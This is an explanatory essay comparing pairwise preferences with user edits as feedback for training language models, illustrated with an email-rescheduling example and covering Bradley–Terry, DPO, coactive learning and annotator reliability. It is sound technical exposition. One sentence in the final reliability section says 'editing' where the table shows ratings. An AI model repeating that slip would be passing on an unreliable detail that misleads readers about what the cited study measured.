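# What edits reveal about human intent compared with pairwise preferences

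## Comparisons, edits and how models learn from them

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Developers first train it on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet. The model is then fluent but not particularly inclined to do what a user asks, so developers collect people's feedback on its outputs and train it further on that. The most common kind of feedback is a pairwise preference, or comparison, in which someone reads two outputs for the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparisons are easy to collect, and the survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) reports that most large-scale training efforts rely mainly on them.

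People also give feedback, often without meaning to, when they change a machine's text until it suits them. Any such change is an edit, and it leaves two texts, one from before and one from after. Editing machine text is a much older habit than chatting with a language model, and plans for it date from 1958. Comparisons and edits are both evidence of what a person wants, but they can mislead in different ways.

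### One email, five kinds of feedback

Suppose a woman asks a model to tell her friend Sam Okafor that their lunch has moved to Thursday. The model writes a draft, which here means its output before anyone changes it:

> Dear Mr. Okafor, I am writing to inform you that our lunch will now take place on Tuesday. Please accept my sincere apologies for any inconvenience this may cause.

The date is wrong, the tone is too formal for a friend, and the whole thing is too long. She could respond in any of these ways:

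| Kind of feedback | What she gives back |
|---|---|
| Comparison | She prefers another output: "Hi Sam, just a quick note that our lunch has moved to Tuesday. Hope that still suits you!" |
| Error marking | She highlights "Dear Mr. Okafor", "Tuesday" and the whole second sentence |
| Correction | She changes "Tuesday" to "Thursday" and leaves the rest |
| Rewrite | "Hi Sam, lunch is on Thursday now. See you then!" |
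| Written critique | "Wrong day, and far too stiff and long for a friend" |

A comparison only puts two texts in order. For example, an annotator might pick the second output because it is friendlier and shorter, even though it gives the wrong date. Rankings and ratings are closely related to comparisons. A ranking of several outputs breaks down into comparisons (a ranking of four gives six), and a rating puts a number on one output by itself.

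An error marking highlights faulty words without replacing them. *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation* (2024) asked professional translators to consider which words they would have to delete or change to reach a correct translation, click on those words, and keep the markings minimal. In effect, the annotator works out a correction mentally but records only its location. The highlight on the second sentence of the email could therefore mean "delete this" or "say this less grandly", and the data don't show which. Annotators also can't highlight a missing word. In *Correct Me If You Can* (2020), Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler had ten people, mostly translation students, mark and correct machine translations. The participants could not show an omission or a wrong word order with the marking tool.

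A correction fixes an error in place, while a rewrite replaces most of the text. The difference is one of degree, but it matters because a rewrite depends little on the draft. She might have written much the same message to Sam without seeing the model's attempt. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* therefore classes rewrites as demonstrations, examples for a model to imitate, and uses "edits" only for local insertions, deletions and replacements. Here, "edits" covers both. A written critique gives the reason for a complaint but doesn't change the text, so a person or model still has to replace the wording that was "too stiff".

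Any edit can also be treated as a comparison in which the edited version beats the draft, and the two texts then form an edit pair. For this reason, *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) treats editing as a special case of pairwise comparison. In an ordinary comparison, the model wrote both texts and the person could only choose between them, whereas in an edit pair the person wrote at least part of the winner. After a small correction, the two texts may differ by a single word.

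### Training on comparisons

To learn from choices, a training program needs an assumption that connects them to quality. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model. It supposes that every output has a hidden score, and that the higher-scoring output wins more often, though not always:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

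Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two outputs, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. When the scores differ by 1, the higher-scoring output wins about 73% of the time, and when they differ by 3, it wins about 95% of the time.

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 10 to both scores leaves every predicted choice the same, so the scores have no natural zero. Under this model, no number of comparisons between the two emails to Sam can establish that either one is fit to send.

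Developers can't observe the scores directly, so they train a second network, the reward model, to estimate them. It is typically a copy of the language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimizing $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over all the pairs, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. The language model then generates outputs, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting far from its starting point, partly because the reward model's estimates become unreliable on text unlike its training data. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

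It works, but it involves several networks and can be unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO for short, trains the language model on the pairs directly by minimizing

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \quad \text{where } s(y) = \beta \log \big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

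averaged over the data. The quantity $s(y)$ tracks how far training has raised or lowered the probability of an output. $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to output $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a frozen copy of the starting model gives to it. The number $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to that copy.

The equation is the reward model's loss with another expression in place of the score, and the substitution takes two steps. For any reward, the best possible outcome of the penalized practice stage is a model that gives each output the starting model's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives $\beta \log (\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term from the rescaling. That term takes an enormous amount of computation because it sums over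 every possible output. But it depends only on the prompt, and both outputs in a comparison share a prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

Before training, the model and its frozen copy are identical, so the ratio is 1 for both outputs and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the friendly email and halves that of the stiff one, the loss on that pair drops to about 0.63 with $\beta$ at 0.1. Each update pushes the winner's probability up and the loser's down, and gives the most weight to pairs that the model still has in the wrong order. When Rafailov and colleagues removed that weighting, the model could degenerate.

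### Training on a finished text

A correction or a rewrite permits something simpler, because it contains a text that the person has approved, or at any rate stopped changing. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of that text. Kreutzer and colleagues write the quantity to maximize, for corrected translations, as

$$L(\theta) = \sum_{x,\,y^*} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta\big(y^*_t \mid x;\, y^*_{<t}\big)$$

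where $x$ is the input, $y^*$ is the corrected output, $y^*_t$ is its $t$-th token (a word or part of one), $y^*_{<t}$ is everything before that token, and $T$ is the number of tokens. At each position the model sees the input and the correct text so far, and training makes the next correct token more likely.

This formula doesn't include the draft. If she changes only "Tuesday" to "Thursday", SFT treats "Thursday" and "sincere apologies" the same way, as words to produce more often, even though she typed the first and only kept the second. DPO on the edit pair does use the draft, but it trains on how probable one text is relative to the other, not on the probability of either text alone. Neither method was designed for one-word differences, and researchers have since adapted both.

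In practice, training often combines SFT and comparisons. RLHF usually begins with a round of SFT on good examples, and people then compare outputs from the resulting model.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from translation

Post-editing means correcting machine translation by hand. Koponen (2016), in *Is machine translation post-editing worth the effort?*, traces it to a 1958 plan at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, for translating Russian scientific papers into English. The plan required post-editors to know English grammar and the technical vocabulary, but not Russian. The programme ended in the early 1960s, and in 1966 a US committee, ALPAC, concluded that post-editing was not worth the effort compared with ordinary translation. The first study devoted to post-editing nevertheless appeared in 1967, and from the 1970s the European Union, the Pan-American Health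 Organization and some companies used it routinely.

Post-editing is now a normal part of a translator's job. The language companies and freelancers who answered ELIS Research's *European Language Industry Survey 2025* (2025), mostly small European firms and individuals, reported using machine translation in more than half of their professional translation work. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) asked members of Quebec's professional association in late 2025 whether their work was moving from translating from scratch toward post-editing, and more agreed than disagreed. The international standard for post-editing, which ISO (2017) wrote for "machine translation output", is being revised. The draft that DIN (2026), the German standards body, opened for comment in September 2026 uses the term "non-human translation output" instead.

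People have edited machine translations for a living for decades, and each finished job can leave a source text, a draft and an edited version. The source text is also useful for research because it determines what the translation must mean, so a third person can check whether a given change was necessary. An email to a friend has no source text to check against, so results from translation may not hold for edits to emails.

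Post-editors also work to a brief. Koponen describes industry guidelines from 2010 that define two levels of quality. A "good enough" translation is accurate and comprehensible, though its grammar or style may be imperfect, while a "publishable" one is comparable in quality to a human translation. An editor working to the first standard might change only the date in the email to Sam, but would probably also change the tone if working to the second. An edit therefore reflects the brief as well as the editor's taste, so anyone reading a log of edits needs to know the brief.

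### Counting edits

The simplest measure of an edit is the edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. If we count words and ignore punctuation, the correction of the email has a distance of 1, and the rewrite has a distance of 27 (8 substitutions and 19 deletions) from the 29-word draft.

Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) adapted this measure for translation in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. They counted moving a whole phrase as one edit, and they divided the total number of edits by the length of the reference, a correct translation used for comparison (or by the average length, if there are several). The result is the translation edit rate, or TER. In their example, the machine translation was "this week the Saudis denied information published in the new york times" and the reference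 was "Saudi Arabia denied this week information published in the American new york times". Turning the first into the second takes one move, two substitutions and one insertion, so the TER is 4 edits over 13 words, or 31%.

The sentence lost only the word "American" but scored poorly because it was compared with somebody else's wording. Snover and colleagues therefore had people edit the machine's own output until it was fluent and carried the right meaning, then counted the edits needed to reach that version. On 100 Arabic sentences, each translated by two systems, the average edit rate fell from 49.6% against four ready-made references to 33.5% against the edited versions. They called the new measure the human-targeted rate, or HTER. They also coached the editors to make as few changes as possible, so HTER estimates the smallest sufficient repair. An uncoached editor may well change more.

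Edit distance measures only the size of an edit. Deleting the apology from the email counts as 11 edits and fixing the date counts as 1, but the date matters more because the wrong one would leave Sam alone in a restaurant.

### What "intent" means

A person's intent is the output they would endorse on reflection, having read it carefully and with the relevant facts in mind. (Often several outputs would do equally well.)

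This notion is more demanding than some others in use. Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes an AI system that does what a person instructs from one that does what the person means, and adds that even a clearly expressed intention may be faulty. Another notion is revealed preference, which is what someone's behaviour suggests they want. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preference is not enough, since preferences can be underspecified or misinformed, can harm the person who has them, and can adapt to circumstances. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) still uses preferences, but as proxies for the values, norms and reasons from which people construct them, not as the target of alignment.

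Edits, like comparisons and clicks, are behaviour, and they can fail to show what a person wants, since the person may be in a hurry. The woman writing to Sam chose an email with the wrong day because both options had the wrong day. When she edited the draft instead, she corrected the day but left "Dear Mr. Okafor" in place. If she saw either message the next morning, she would probably say it wasn't what she wanted.

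## What a comparison and an edit each say about the person's aim

How much a choice reveals depends on what else the person could have chosen. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, built a general theory of feedback on this idea. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick what serves their aim but sometimes slips. Their examples come from robotics, where people judge a robot's path, but the theory carries over to text:

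$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta r(\psi(c'))}}$$

Here $C$ is the set of options, $c$ is the one the person chose, and $r$ is the hidden score from the Bradley–Terry model. The function $\psi$ turns an option into an output that $r$ can score. In a comparison the option is already an output, so $\psi$ leaves it unchanged. $\beta$ sets how reliably the person picks the best option. When $\beta$ is 0 they pick at random, and when it is large they almost always pick the highest-scoring option. With two texts in $C$ and $\beta$ equal to 1, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model.

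Jeon and colleagues illustrate the theory with a robot that has to cross a small grid with a rug in it. The robot doesn't know whether the person minds it crossing the rug, minds dirt on the rug, or wants it to reach a particular square. If the person chooses between a route over the rug and a route around it, the choice shows what they think of crossing the rug but nothing about the target square, because both routes end there. If the person demonstrates a route instead, the robot can also learn that the target matters, because the person chose that route over all the ones that end elsewhere. A correction to the robot's own route rules out about as much as a demonstration does, but it leaves the target in doubt because every available correction ends there. Similarly, both emails to Sam gave the day as Tuesday, so a choice between them could not show that the day was wrong.

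### An edit as a choice among reachable texts

An editor can choose any text she is able to turn the draft into, but some of those texts take one keystroke and others take an hour. A simple model subtracts the effort from the score:

$$P(y' \mid y) = \frac{e^{\,r(y') - \lambda d(y, y')}}{\sum_{z} e^{\,r(z) - \lambda d(y, z)}}$$

The draft is $y$, the edited text is $y'$, and $z$ runs over every text the editor could have produced, including the untouched draft. $r(y')$ is how well the edited text suits her, $d(y,y')$ is its distance from the draft, and $\lambda$ is the penalty she puts on each unit of change. *Physical Interaction as Communication* (Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2021) used a model of this form for people who push a robot's arm off its planned path, with distance measured as the squared difference between the old and new paths. For text, the edit distance in words will do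 as a rough measure, though it overstates the effort of deleting a long sentence, which takes a few seconds.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 0.2, and fixing the day and deleting the apology would each raise the email's score by 1. Fixing the day takes 1 edit, for a penalty of 0.2, and deleting the apology takes 11 edits, for a penalty of 2.2. If we consider each change alone, she fixes the day with probability $\sigma(1 - 0.2)$, or 69%, and deletes the apology with probability $\sigma(1 - 2.2)$, or 23%. She is about three times as likely to fix the day, even though she dislikes the two faults equally.

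So if the apology survives, she may like it, or she may dislike it by less than the trouble of removing it. A program that sees a single edit and doesn't know $\lambda$ can't tell which. With $\lambda$ at zero the draft has no influence and the edit is as good as a demonstration. With a very high $\lambda$ she leaves nearly everything alone, and her silence means almost nothing. (Editors do leave faults in place, sometimes because they never notice them.)

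The model also shows why an edit can be more informative than a comparison. If a person never makes mistakes, her comparison implies that one text scores at least as high as one other. Her edit implies that $r(y') - \lambda d(y,y')$ is at least as high as the same quantity for every other text within her reach, which could be thousands of inequalities. But the program has to infer which texts were within her reach. Jeon and colleagues warn that when the set of options is unseen, a wrong inference about it can lead to wrong conclusions about what the person wants. For example, if it never occurred to her that an email could do without an apology, leaving the apology in is not evidence that she likes it.

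A more cautious program can narrow the set to two options, the draft and the edited version, and conclude only that she prefers the edited version. Jeon and colleagues list this reading separately as "improvement". An edit pair relies on this reading, which discards whatever the program might have learned from the edits she didn't make.

They also point out that people choose which kind of feedback to give. The woman could have asked for a new draft or written her own, so her decision to edit this one suggests it was close enough to what she wanted to be worth saving.

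### Learning from edits that only improve

Most edits stop short of the best possible text. In Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, the question is whether a program can still learn to produce nearly the best outputs from such edits. In each round of coactive learning, the program receives a request $x_t$ and presents an output $y_t$, and the person returns a version $\bar{y}_t$ that they like better. One of their examples is a reader who corrects some of the errors in a machine-translated wiki page. The program never sees a score, yet its success depends on one. It tries to keep its average regret low:

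$$\text{REG}_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(U(x_t, y_t^*) - U(x_t, y_t)\big)$$

$U$ is the person's hidden score for an output, $y_t^*$ is the best possible output for that request, and $T$ is the number of rounds. Regret is how far the program's outputs score below the best ones on average.

A bare improvement isn't enough for a guarantee. Somebody might tidy one comma per email and leave the wrong day in every time. Shivaswamy and Joachims therefore measure the quality of an edit as a fraction of what was possible:

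$$U(x_t,\bar{y}_t) - U(x_t,y_t) \;\geq\; \alpha\,\big(U(x_t,y_t^*) - U(x_t,y_t)\big) - \xi_t$$

If $\alpha$ is 0.2 and a draft scores 10 points below the best text, the edit should recover at least 2 of those points. The slack $\xi_t$ covers rounds where the edit recovers less, including those where it makes the text worse.

Their algorithm is short. It describes each text by a list of numbers, which for emails might include the length and the count of apologies, and it keeps a weight for each number. It presents the text with the highest weighted total. After the edit, it adds the edited text's numbers to the weights and subtracts the draft's. If people keep cutting apologies, the weight on apologies falls, and drafts with apologies stop winning. They proved that

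$$\text{REG}_T \;\leq\; \frac{1}{\alpha T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\xi_t \;+\; \frac{2R\,\lVert w_*\rVert}{\alpha\sqrt{T}}$$

where $R$ is the largest size the list of numbers can have and $w_*$ is the true set of weights, on the assumption that the person's score really is a weighted total. If every edit meets the standard with no slack, only the last term remains, and it shrinks with the square root of the number of rounds. Four times as many edits halve it. Shivaswamy and Joachims also proved that no algorithm can beat this rate in general.

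The parameter $\alpha$ measures the person's skill as the minimum share of the possible gain that their edits recover. If that share is a tenth, the program's guarantee is ten times weaker than it would be with a perfect editor, though performance in practice can suffer less. When Shivaswamy and Joachims simulated people reordering search results, regret at $\alpha = 0.1$ was much less than ten times the regret at $\alpha = 1$, because the edits were often better than the minimum that $\alpha = 0.1$ required.

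Slack is a more serious problem, because if edits fall short of the standard by half a point on average and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the guarantee never gets below 2.5 points, no matter how many edits the program receives. People do make needless or harmful changes, and *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians' edits to machine-written notes, warns against treating all edits as correct. Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether real behaviour meets even the weaker condition of being an improvement, using data from 16 students who used a search engine. They moved every result a student had clicked to the top of the list, and asked human assessors which results were relevant. The new list was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In most of the remaining cases, the clicks hadn't changed the list. However, an editor can damage a paragraph in ways that a click can't damage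 a list.

Coactive learning is closely linked to the edit model. When Losey and colleagues derived an approximate way to learn from their model, they got the same add-and-subtract rule. The effort term dropped out because it doesn't depend on the weights. Under this rule, if an edit leaves the number of apologies unchanged, the weight on apologies doesn't change either. A learner using the rule therefore infers nothing from what the editor left alone, which is probably wise when $\lambda$ is unknown.

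The method draws conclusions from everything the edit changed, including things the person didn't mean to change. Someone pushing a robot's arm closer to the table may accidentally tilt the cup it is holding. Losey and colleagues responded with a stricter rule that updates only the feature the person most probably meant to change. Text edits have the same problem. Deleting an apology from an email makes it both shorter and less formal, but the person may have cared about only one of these changes.

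The original guarantee doesn't cover large language models, because they don't compute weighted totals of a few numbers. Tucker, Brantley and colleagues (2024) proved a more general one in *Coactive Learning for Large Language Models using Implicit User Feedback*. Their bound keeps the slack term and replaces the square-root term with the average error of whatever method learns from the pairs, again divided by $\alpha$. The bound holds for any such method, but it is weak unless the method learns well. They tested the approach on simulated edits.

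### How many bits?

A comparison has two possible results, so it carries at most one bit, the information in a yes-or-no answer with even odds. An edit has a vast number of possible results. If a program treated all 29 words of the draft as equally likely to change, and 50,000 replacements as equally likely, then changing "Tuesday" to "Thursday" would carry $\log_2(29 \times 50{,}000)$, or about 20 bits. By the same rough calculation, the ten-word rewrite carries about 156 bits. Measured with a program that can predict English, the edit would carry many fewer bits, but still far more than one.

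Most of those bits are about wording. The rewrite ends with "See you then!", but she would have been just as happy with "See you there!" For a program inferring her aim, the relevant quantity is how much the edit reduces uncertainty about that aim, which is much smaller.

For example, suppose the program has flagged three possible faults in the draft: the day, the formal tone and the length. It assigns each a 50% chance of mattering to her, independently of the others. That makes eight equally likely combinations, or 3 bits to learn. If she edits without mistakes, she changes exactly what matters to her, and the edit reveals all 3 bits.

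For less careful editors we need the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $p$, which measures how uncertain it is:

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

The entropy of a yes-or-no outcome is 1 bit at even odds and zero when the outcome is certain. The information about each fault is the entropy of whether the person changes it, minus the entropy that would remain if the program were told whether the fault mattered.

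If an editor has a 0.6 probability of fixing any fault that matters and never touches the others, she changes any given fault with probability $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$, which has an entropy of 0.881 bits. Once we know whether the fault matters, the entropy of her behaviour is $H(0.6) = 0.971$ bits if it does and zero if it doesn't, for an average of 0.485 bits. The difference is 0.396 bits per fault, or 1.19 bits for all three.

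Now let her also change each fault that doesn't matter with probability 0.1. The chance of a change rises to 0.35, and the rest of the sum follows in the same way:

| Editor | Chance of changing a fault | Entropy of the change | Entropy left if we know whether it matters | Bits per fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faultless | 0.50 | 1.000 | 0 | 1.000 | 3.00 |
| Misses 40% of what matters | 0.30 | 0.881 | 0.485 | 0.396 | 1.19 |
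| Also changes 10% of what doesn't | 0.35 | 0.934 | 0.720 | 0.214 | 0.64 |

A few needless changes remove nearly half of the information left after her misses. If she made none, any change would prove that the fault mattered, but with them the probability falls to 0.30/0.35, or 86%. A fault she left alone matters about three times in ten, with or without needless changes.

Suppose the woman compares two emails. One has the right day but is stiff and long, and the other is friendly and short but has the wrong day. If the day matters to her, it outweighs everything else and she picks the first email. Otherwise she picks the second. If the day is equally likely to matter or not, her choice gives 1 bit, because it reveals exactly whether the day matters. If she picks the email she likes less 10% of the time, her choice gives $1 - H(0.1)$, or 0.53 bits.

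That case favours comparisons. A more obvious test, comparing two emails that differ only in tone, reveals less. If the tone doesn't matter to her, she picks at random, so overall she picks the friendly one with probability 0.75. Even if she makes no mistakes, her choice gives only $H(0.75) - 0.5$, or 0.31 bits.

By this calculation, an edit from the most careless of the three editors gives little more information than one good comparison, and an edit from the middling one gives slightly more than two. An edit also takes longer than a comparison, so 0.64 bits might be too little to justify her time. The calculation also assumes that the program already has the right list of faults and an accurate measure of the editor's carelessness, and it treats a wrong day and a stiff greeting as equally useful to know about.

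### Where the fault is and what would fix it

An edit shows where the fault is, an advantage that the count of bits doesn't capture. If the woman only says she prefers one email to another, the two may differ in twenty places, and any of them could be the reason. If she changes one word, a program has only that word to examine.

An edit can also contain something the model would never have written. Suppose the right day is Thursday, and the model gets it right in one draft out of fifty. The chance that at least one of two drafts has it right is about 4%, so in the other 96% of comparisons the person can't express a preference for Thursday, while an editor can simply type it. Tucker and colleagues describe this as the person guiding the program's exploration. With comparisons, the model writes both texts and has to produce the good one by chance. They also note that, for simple models, the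 guarantee for coactive learning doesn't depend on how many outputs are possible, while a program that learns from comparisons can need an enormous amount of trial and error.

This same advantage means that the Bradley–Terry model, the usual mathematics for preferences, may not fit edit pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that the model can always describe a set of winners and losers if, for a given prompt, the winner and the loser are drawn independently of each other. A text's score is then the logarithm of how much more often it appears as a winner than as a loser. An edited email isn't independent of its draft, since it contains most of the same words. The paper names pairs made by editing the loser as a case where the model may be wrong.

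Edit pairs can still be useful when the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. Training finds the Bradley–Terry scores whose predictions come closest to the recorded choices, and these may be good enough. In *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026) recover the Bradley–Terry model for edit pairs by assuming a "balance equation", a particular relation between how often people edit one text into another and how often they do the reverse. Real edits may not satisfy this assumption.

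### Judging what you couldn't write

In the edit model, a person is unlikely to produce a text far from the draft unless it is very good. The rewrite of the email is 27 edits away, which at a $\lambda$ of 0.2 gives a penalty of 5.4. Suppose she thinks the rewrite is 4 points better than the draft. Shown the two side by side, she would choose the rewrite 98% of the time. If she had only the draft and could either leave it or make this rewrite, she would make the rewrite about 20% of the time. Comparing two distant texts takes little or no more effort than comparing two similar ones.

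Comparisons also force people to trade one thing against another. When the woman had to choose between the right day and a friendly tone, her choice showed which she valued more. An editor can fix both, and her edits then show that each change was worth the effort to her, but not which she would have given up. Some qualities also aren't located in any one part of a text. For example, a reader may find one essay better organized than another without being able to point to a sentence that needs changing.

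Many people can recognize good work that they couldn't produce. Most of us can tell which of two jokes is funnier, even though few of us could fix the worse one. In the choice model, the funnier joke is either missing from the editor's options or takes so much effort to reach that she won't choose it, so her edits can't reveal that she'd prefer it. Coactive learning tolerates this up to a point, since it lets the editor search only the texts she can find. But its guarantee weakens or fails if the drafts get so good that she can no longer make a decent fraction of the possible improvement.

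Developers can get more from a person's ability to recognize a good text by offering more than two. One way is best-of-$N$ selection, where the winner in each training pair is the best of $N$ candidates. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) notes that the judge only needs to identify the best candidate, not score each one. A choice among eight candidates can carry up to $\log_2 8$, or 3 bits, of information, though the judge has to read all eight.

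The two kinds of feedback might therefore suit different stages of training. Jeon and colleagues ran experiments in which a program chose, at each step, the kind of feedback predicted to be most informative. In the environments they tried, demonstrations were best early on, when the program had little information, and comparisons were best later, for fine adjustment. They didn't test edits to text, but a heavy rewrite is close to a demonstration, so I would expect a similar pattern with edits.

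### What comparisons leave open

Comparisons have limits that more data can't remove. Bradley–Terry scores have no natural zero, and *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that they are only comparable between texts linked by a chain of similar comparisons. If annotators compare poems only with poems and emails only with emails, there is no way to tell from the data how any poem scores against any email. Small edits have the same weakness, since each one links a draft only to a similar text.

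Pukdee and colleagues turned this idea into a measure of how well a set of comparisons covers the judgments a reward model will later make. They trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback did best, at 82% accuracy. Among the other three datasets, the one with the best coverage gave 78%. The two that focus on safety gave 74% and 75%, even though their pairs had wider gaps in score.

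A more troubling limit is that people may not notice what makes one text better. When they split evenly between two texts, the Bradley–Terry model rates the texts as about equally good, but *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) argues that most people may have missed a large difference, such as a wrong day in a well-written email. The paper models the log-odds of a choice as $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the real difference in quality, $\beta$ is how much attention that difference gets, and $\eta$ is any habitual leaning, for instance toward longer answers. These three can't be separated using choices alone, however many are collected. Even when the level of attention is known, halving it means that about four times as many comparisons are needed to establish which text is better.

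Uneven attention can put two options in the wrong order even when the majority is right about every pair. In a version of Xing's example, A is better than B and B is better than C. People prefer A to B 60% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, but the difference between B and C is easy to see, and 88% prefer B. With 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first.

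Real data show some evidence of such trouble. Xing examined 15,001 votes between 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, and looked for cycles that no single set of scores could produce. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the votes, compared with 2.5% expected by chance. The effect is small, and it weakens if ties count as half a win for each side. It could also come from pooling different people and prompts, so it doesn't show that inattention was the cause.

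*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025) proves that, in a standard alternative to the Bradley–Terry model, pairwise choices are not enough to determine whether people who value one text highly also tend to value another. The paper uses choices among three texts to recover this.

Neither a comparison nor an edit shows how large an improvement is. Xing measured this for comparisons using 31,854 choices by 25 people about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Each choice gave 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. Response time gave more information about the gap, 0.035 bits, because people averaged 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the gap was widest. These results may not hold for judging prose, but recording how long annotators take would require little extra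 work.

An edit gives a hint about how large the gain is, since in the edit model a person who makes no mistakes changes the text only if the gain is at least $\lambda d(y,y')$. This minimum depends on the weight on effort, $\lambda$, which nobody has measured. For a one-word fix like correcting the day, the minimum is close to zero, however much the fix matters.

*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses a model in which each text has an average score and a spread, and proves that comparisons alone can't determine either. One remedy is to also ask whether each text meets two fixed standards of quality, which determines both. People who edit for their own purposes may supply a rough judgment of this kind when they finish. If the woman corrects the day and sends the email, she has treated it as good enough to send, though perhaps only because she was in a hurry. No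 comparison between two drafts could have shown that.

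## How long each kind of feedback takes and how consistent it is

An edit tends to carry more information than a comparison but takes longer, so a developer with a fixed budget needs to know how many of each a person can give in an hour. The developer also needs to know how consistent the feedback is. If the woman writing to Sam would pick the stiff email on Monday and the friendly one on Tuesday, her choice on either day is weak evidence of what she wants.

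Researchers usually measure consistency with Krippendorff's alpha:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is how much people's answers to the same items differ, and $D_e$ is how much they would differ by chance. Alpha is 1 when people agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Suppose two people judge many pairs of emails, and each picks the first email half the time. By chance they would disagree on 50% of the pairs. If they actually agree on 62% and disagree on 38%, alpha is $1 - 0.38/0.50 = 0.24$.

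When two people disagree, one of them may have been careless, or they may have different tastes. Researchers can partly separate these causes by showing some items twice and computing alpha for each person's own answers. This self-consistency is more relevant than agreement between people for learning what a particular person wants, although people who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are.

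### Ratings and comparisons

In *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*, Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler (2018) tested the common assumption that comparing two things is easier than scoring one. They used machine translations of TED talks from German into English, and chose 400 pairs of translations that were similar in length but different in quality. Sixteen university students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a 5-point scale. Fourteen students judged the pairs, and could answer "no preference". A quarter of the pairs appeared twice.

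| Krippendorff's alpha | Ratings | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Between people, all answers | 0.231 | 0.239 |
| Between people, after adjusting for each rater's habits | 0.282 | – |
| Between people, after dropping inconsistent raters | 0.506 | 0.391 |
| Between people, after dropping disputed translations | 0.324 | 0.352 |
| Each person with themselves, on average | 0.401 | 0.509 |

Before cleaning, the two kinds of feedback were about equally reliable. People were more consistent with themselves when comparing texts than when editing, but with so few participants the difference could easily be chance ($p = 0.16$). If we ignore ties, someone who picks the text they like less about 14% of the time would have an alpha of 0.51.

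The adjustment in the second row corrects for some raters being harsher than others. It subtracts each rater's average score from their ratings and divides the result by the spread of their scores. Comparisons have no equivalent adjustment, but harshness shouldn't affect them, since a harsh judge still has to pick a winner. The filtered ratings in the next two rows include this adjustment.

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler got the figures of 0.51 and 0.39 after dropping the people who were least consistent with themselves. They used a different cutoff for each task, which left 8 of the 16 raters and 5 of the 14 people who made comparisons. When they instead kept everyone and dropped the translations that people disagreed about most, comparisons came out slightly ahead of ratings.

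Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, cite the study as showing that the assumed advantage of comparisons "turned out to be false" for translation, and give only the figures of 0.51 and 0.39. They attribute the 0.39 to filtering out disputed translations, but it came from filtering out participants. Two of them worked on the original study, which found no clear difference between ratings and comparisons before filtering. Its participants found comparing slightly easier than rating, scoring it 5.7 against 4.8 on a scale where 10 was very easy. Raters had trouble weighing different kinds of error against each other, while people making comparisons had trouble with pairs that were alike or equally bad.

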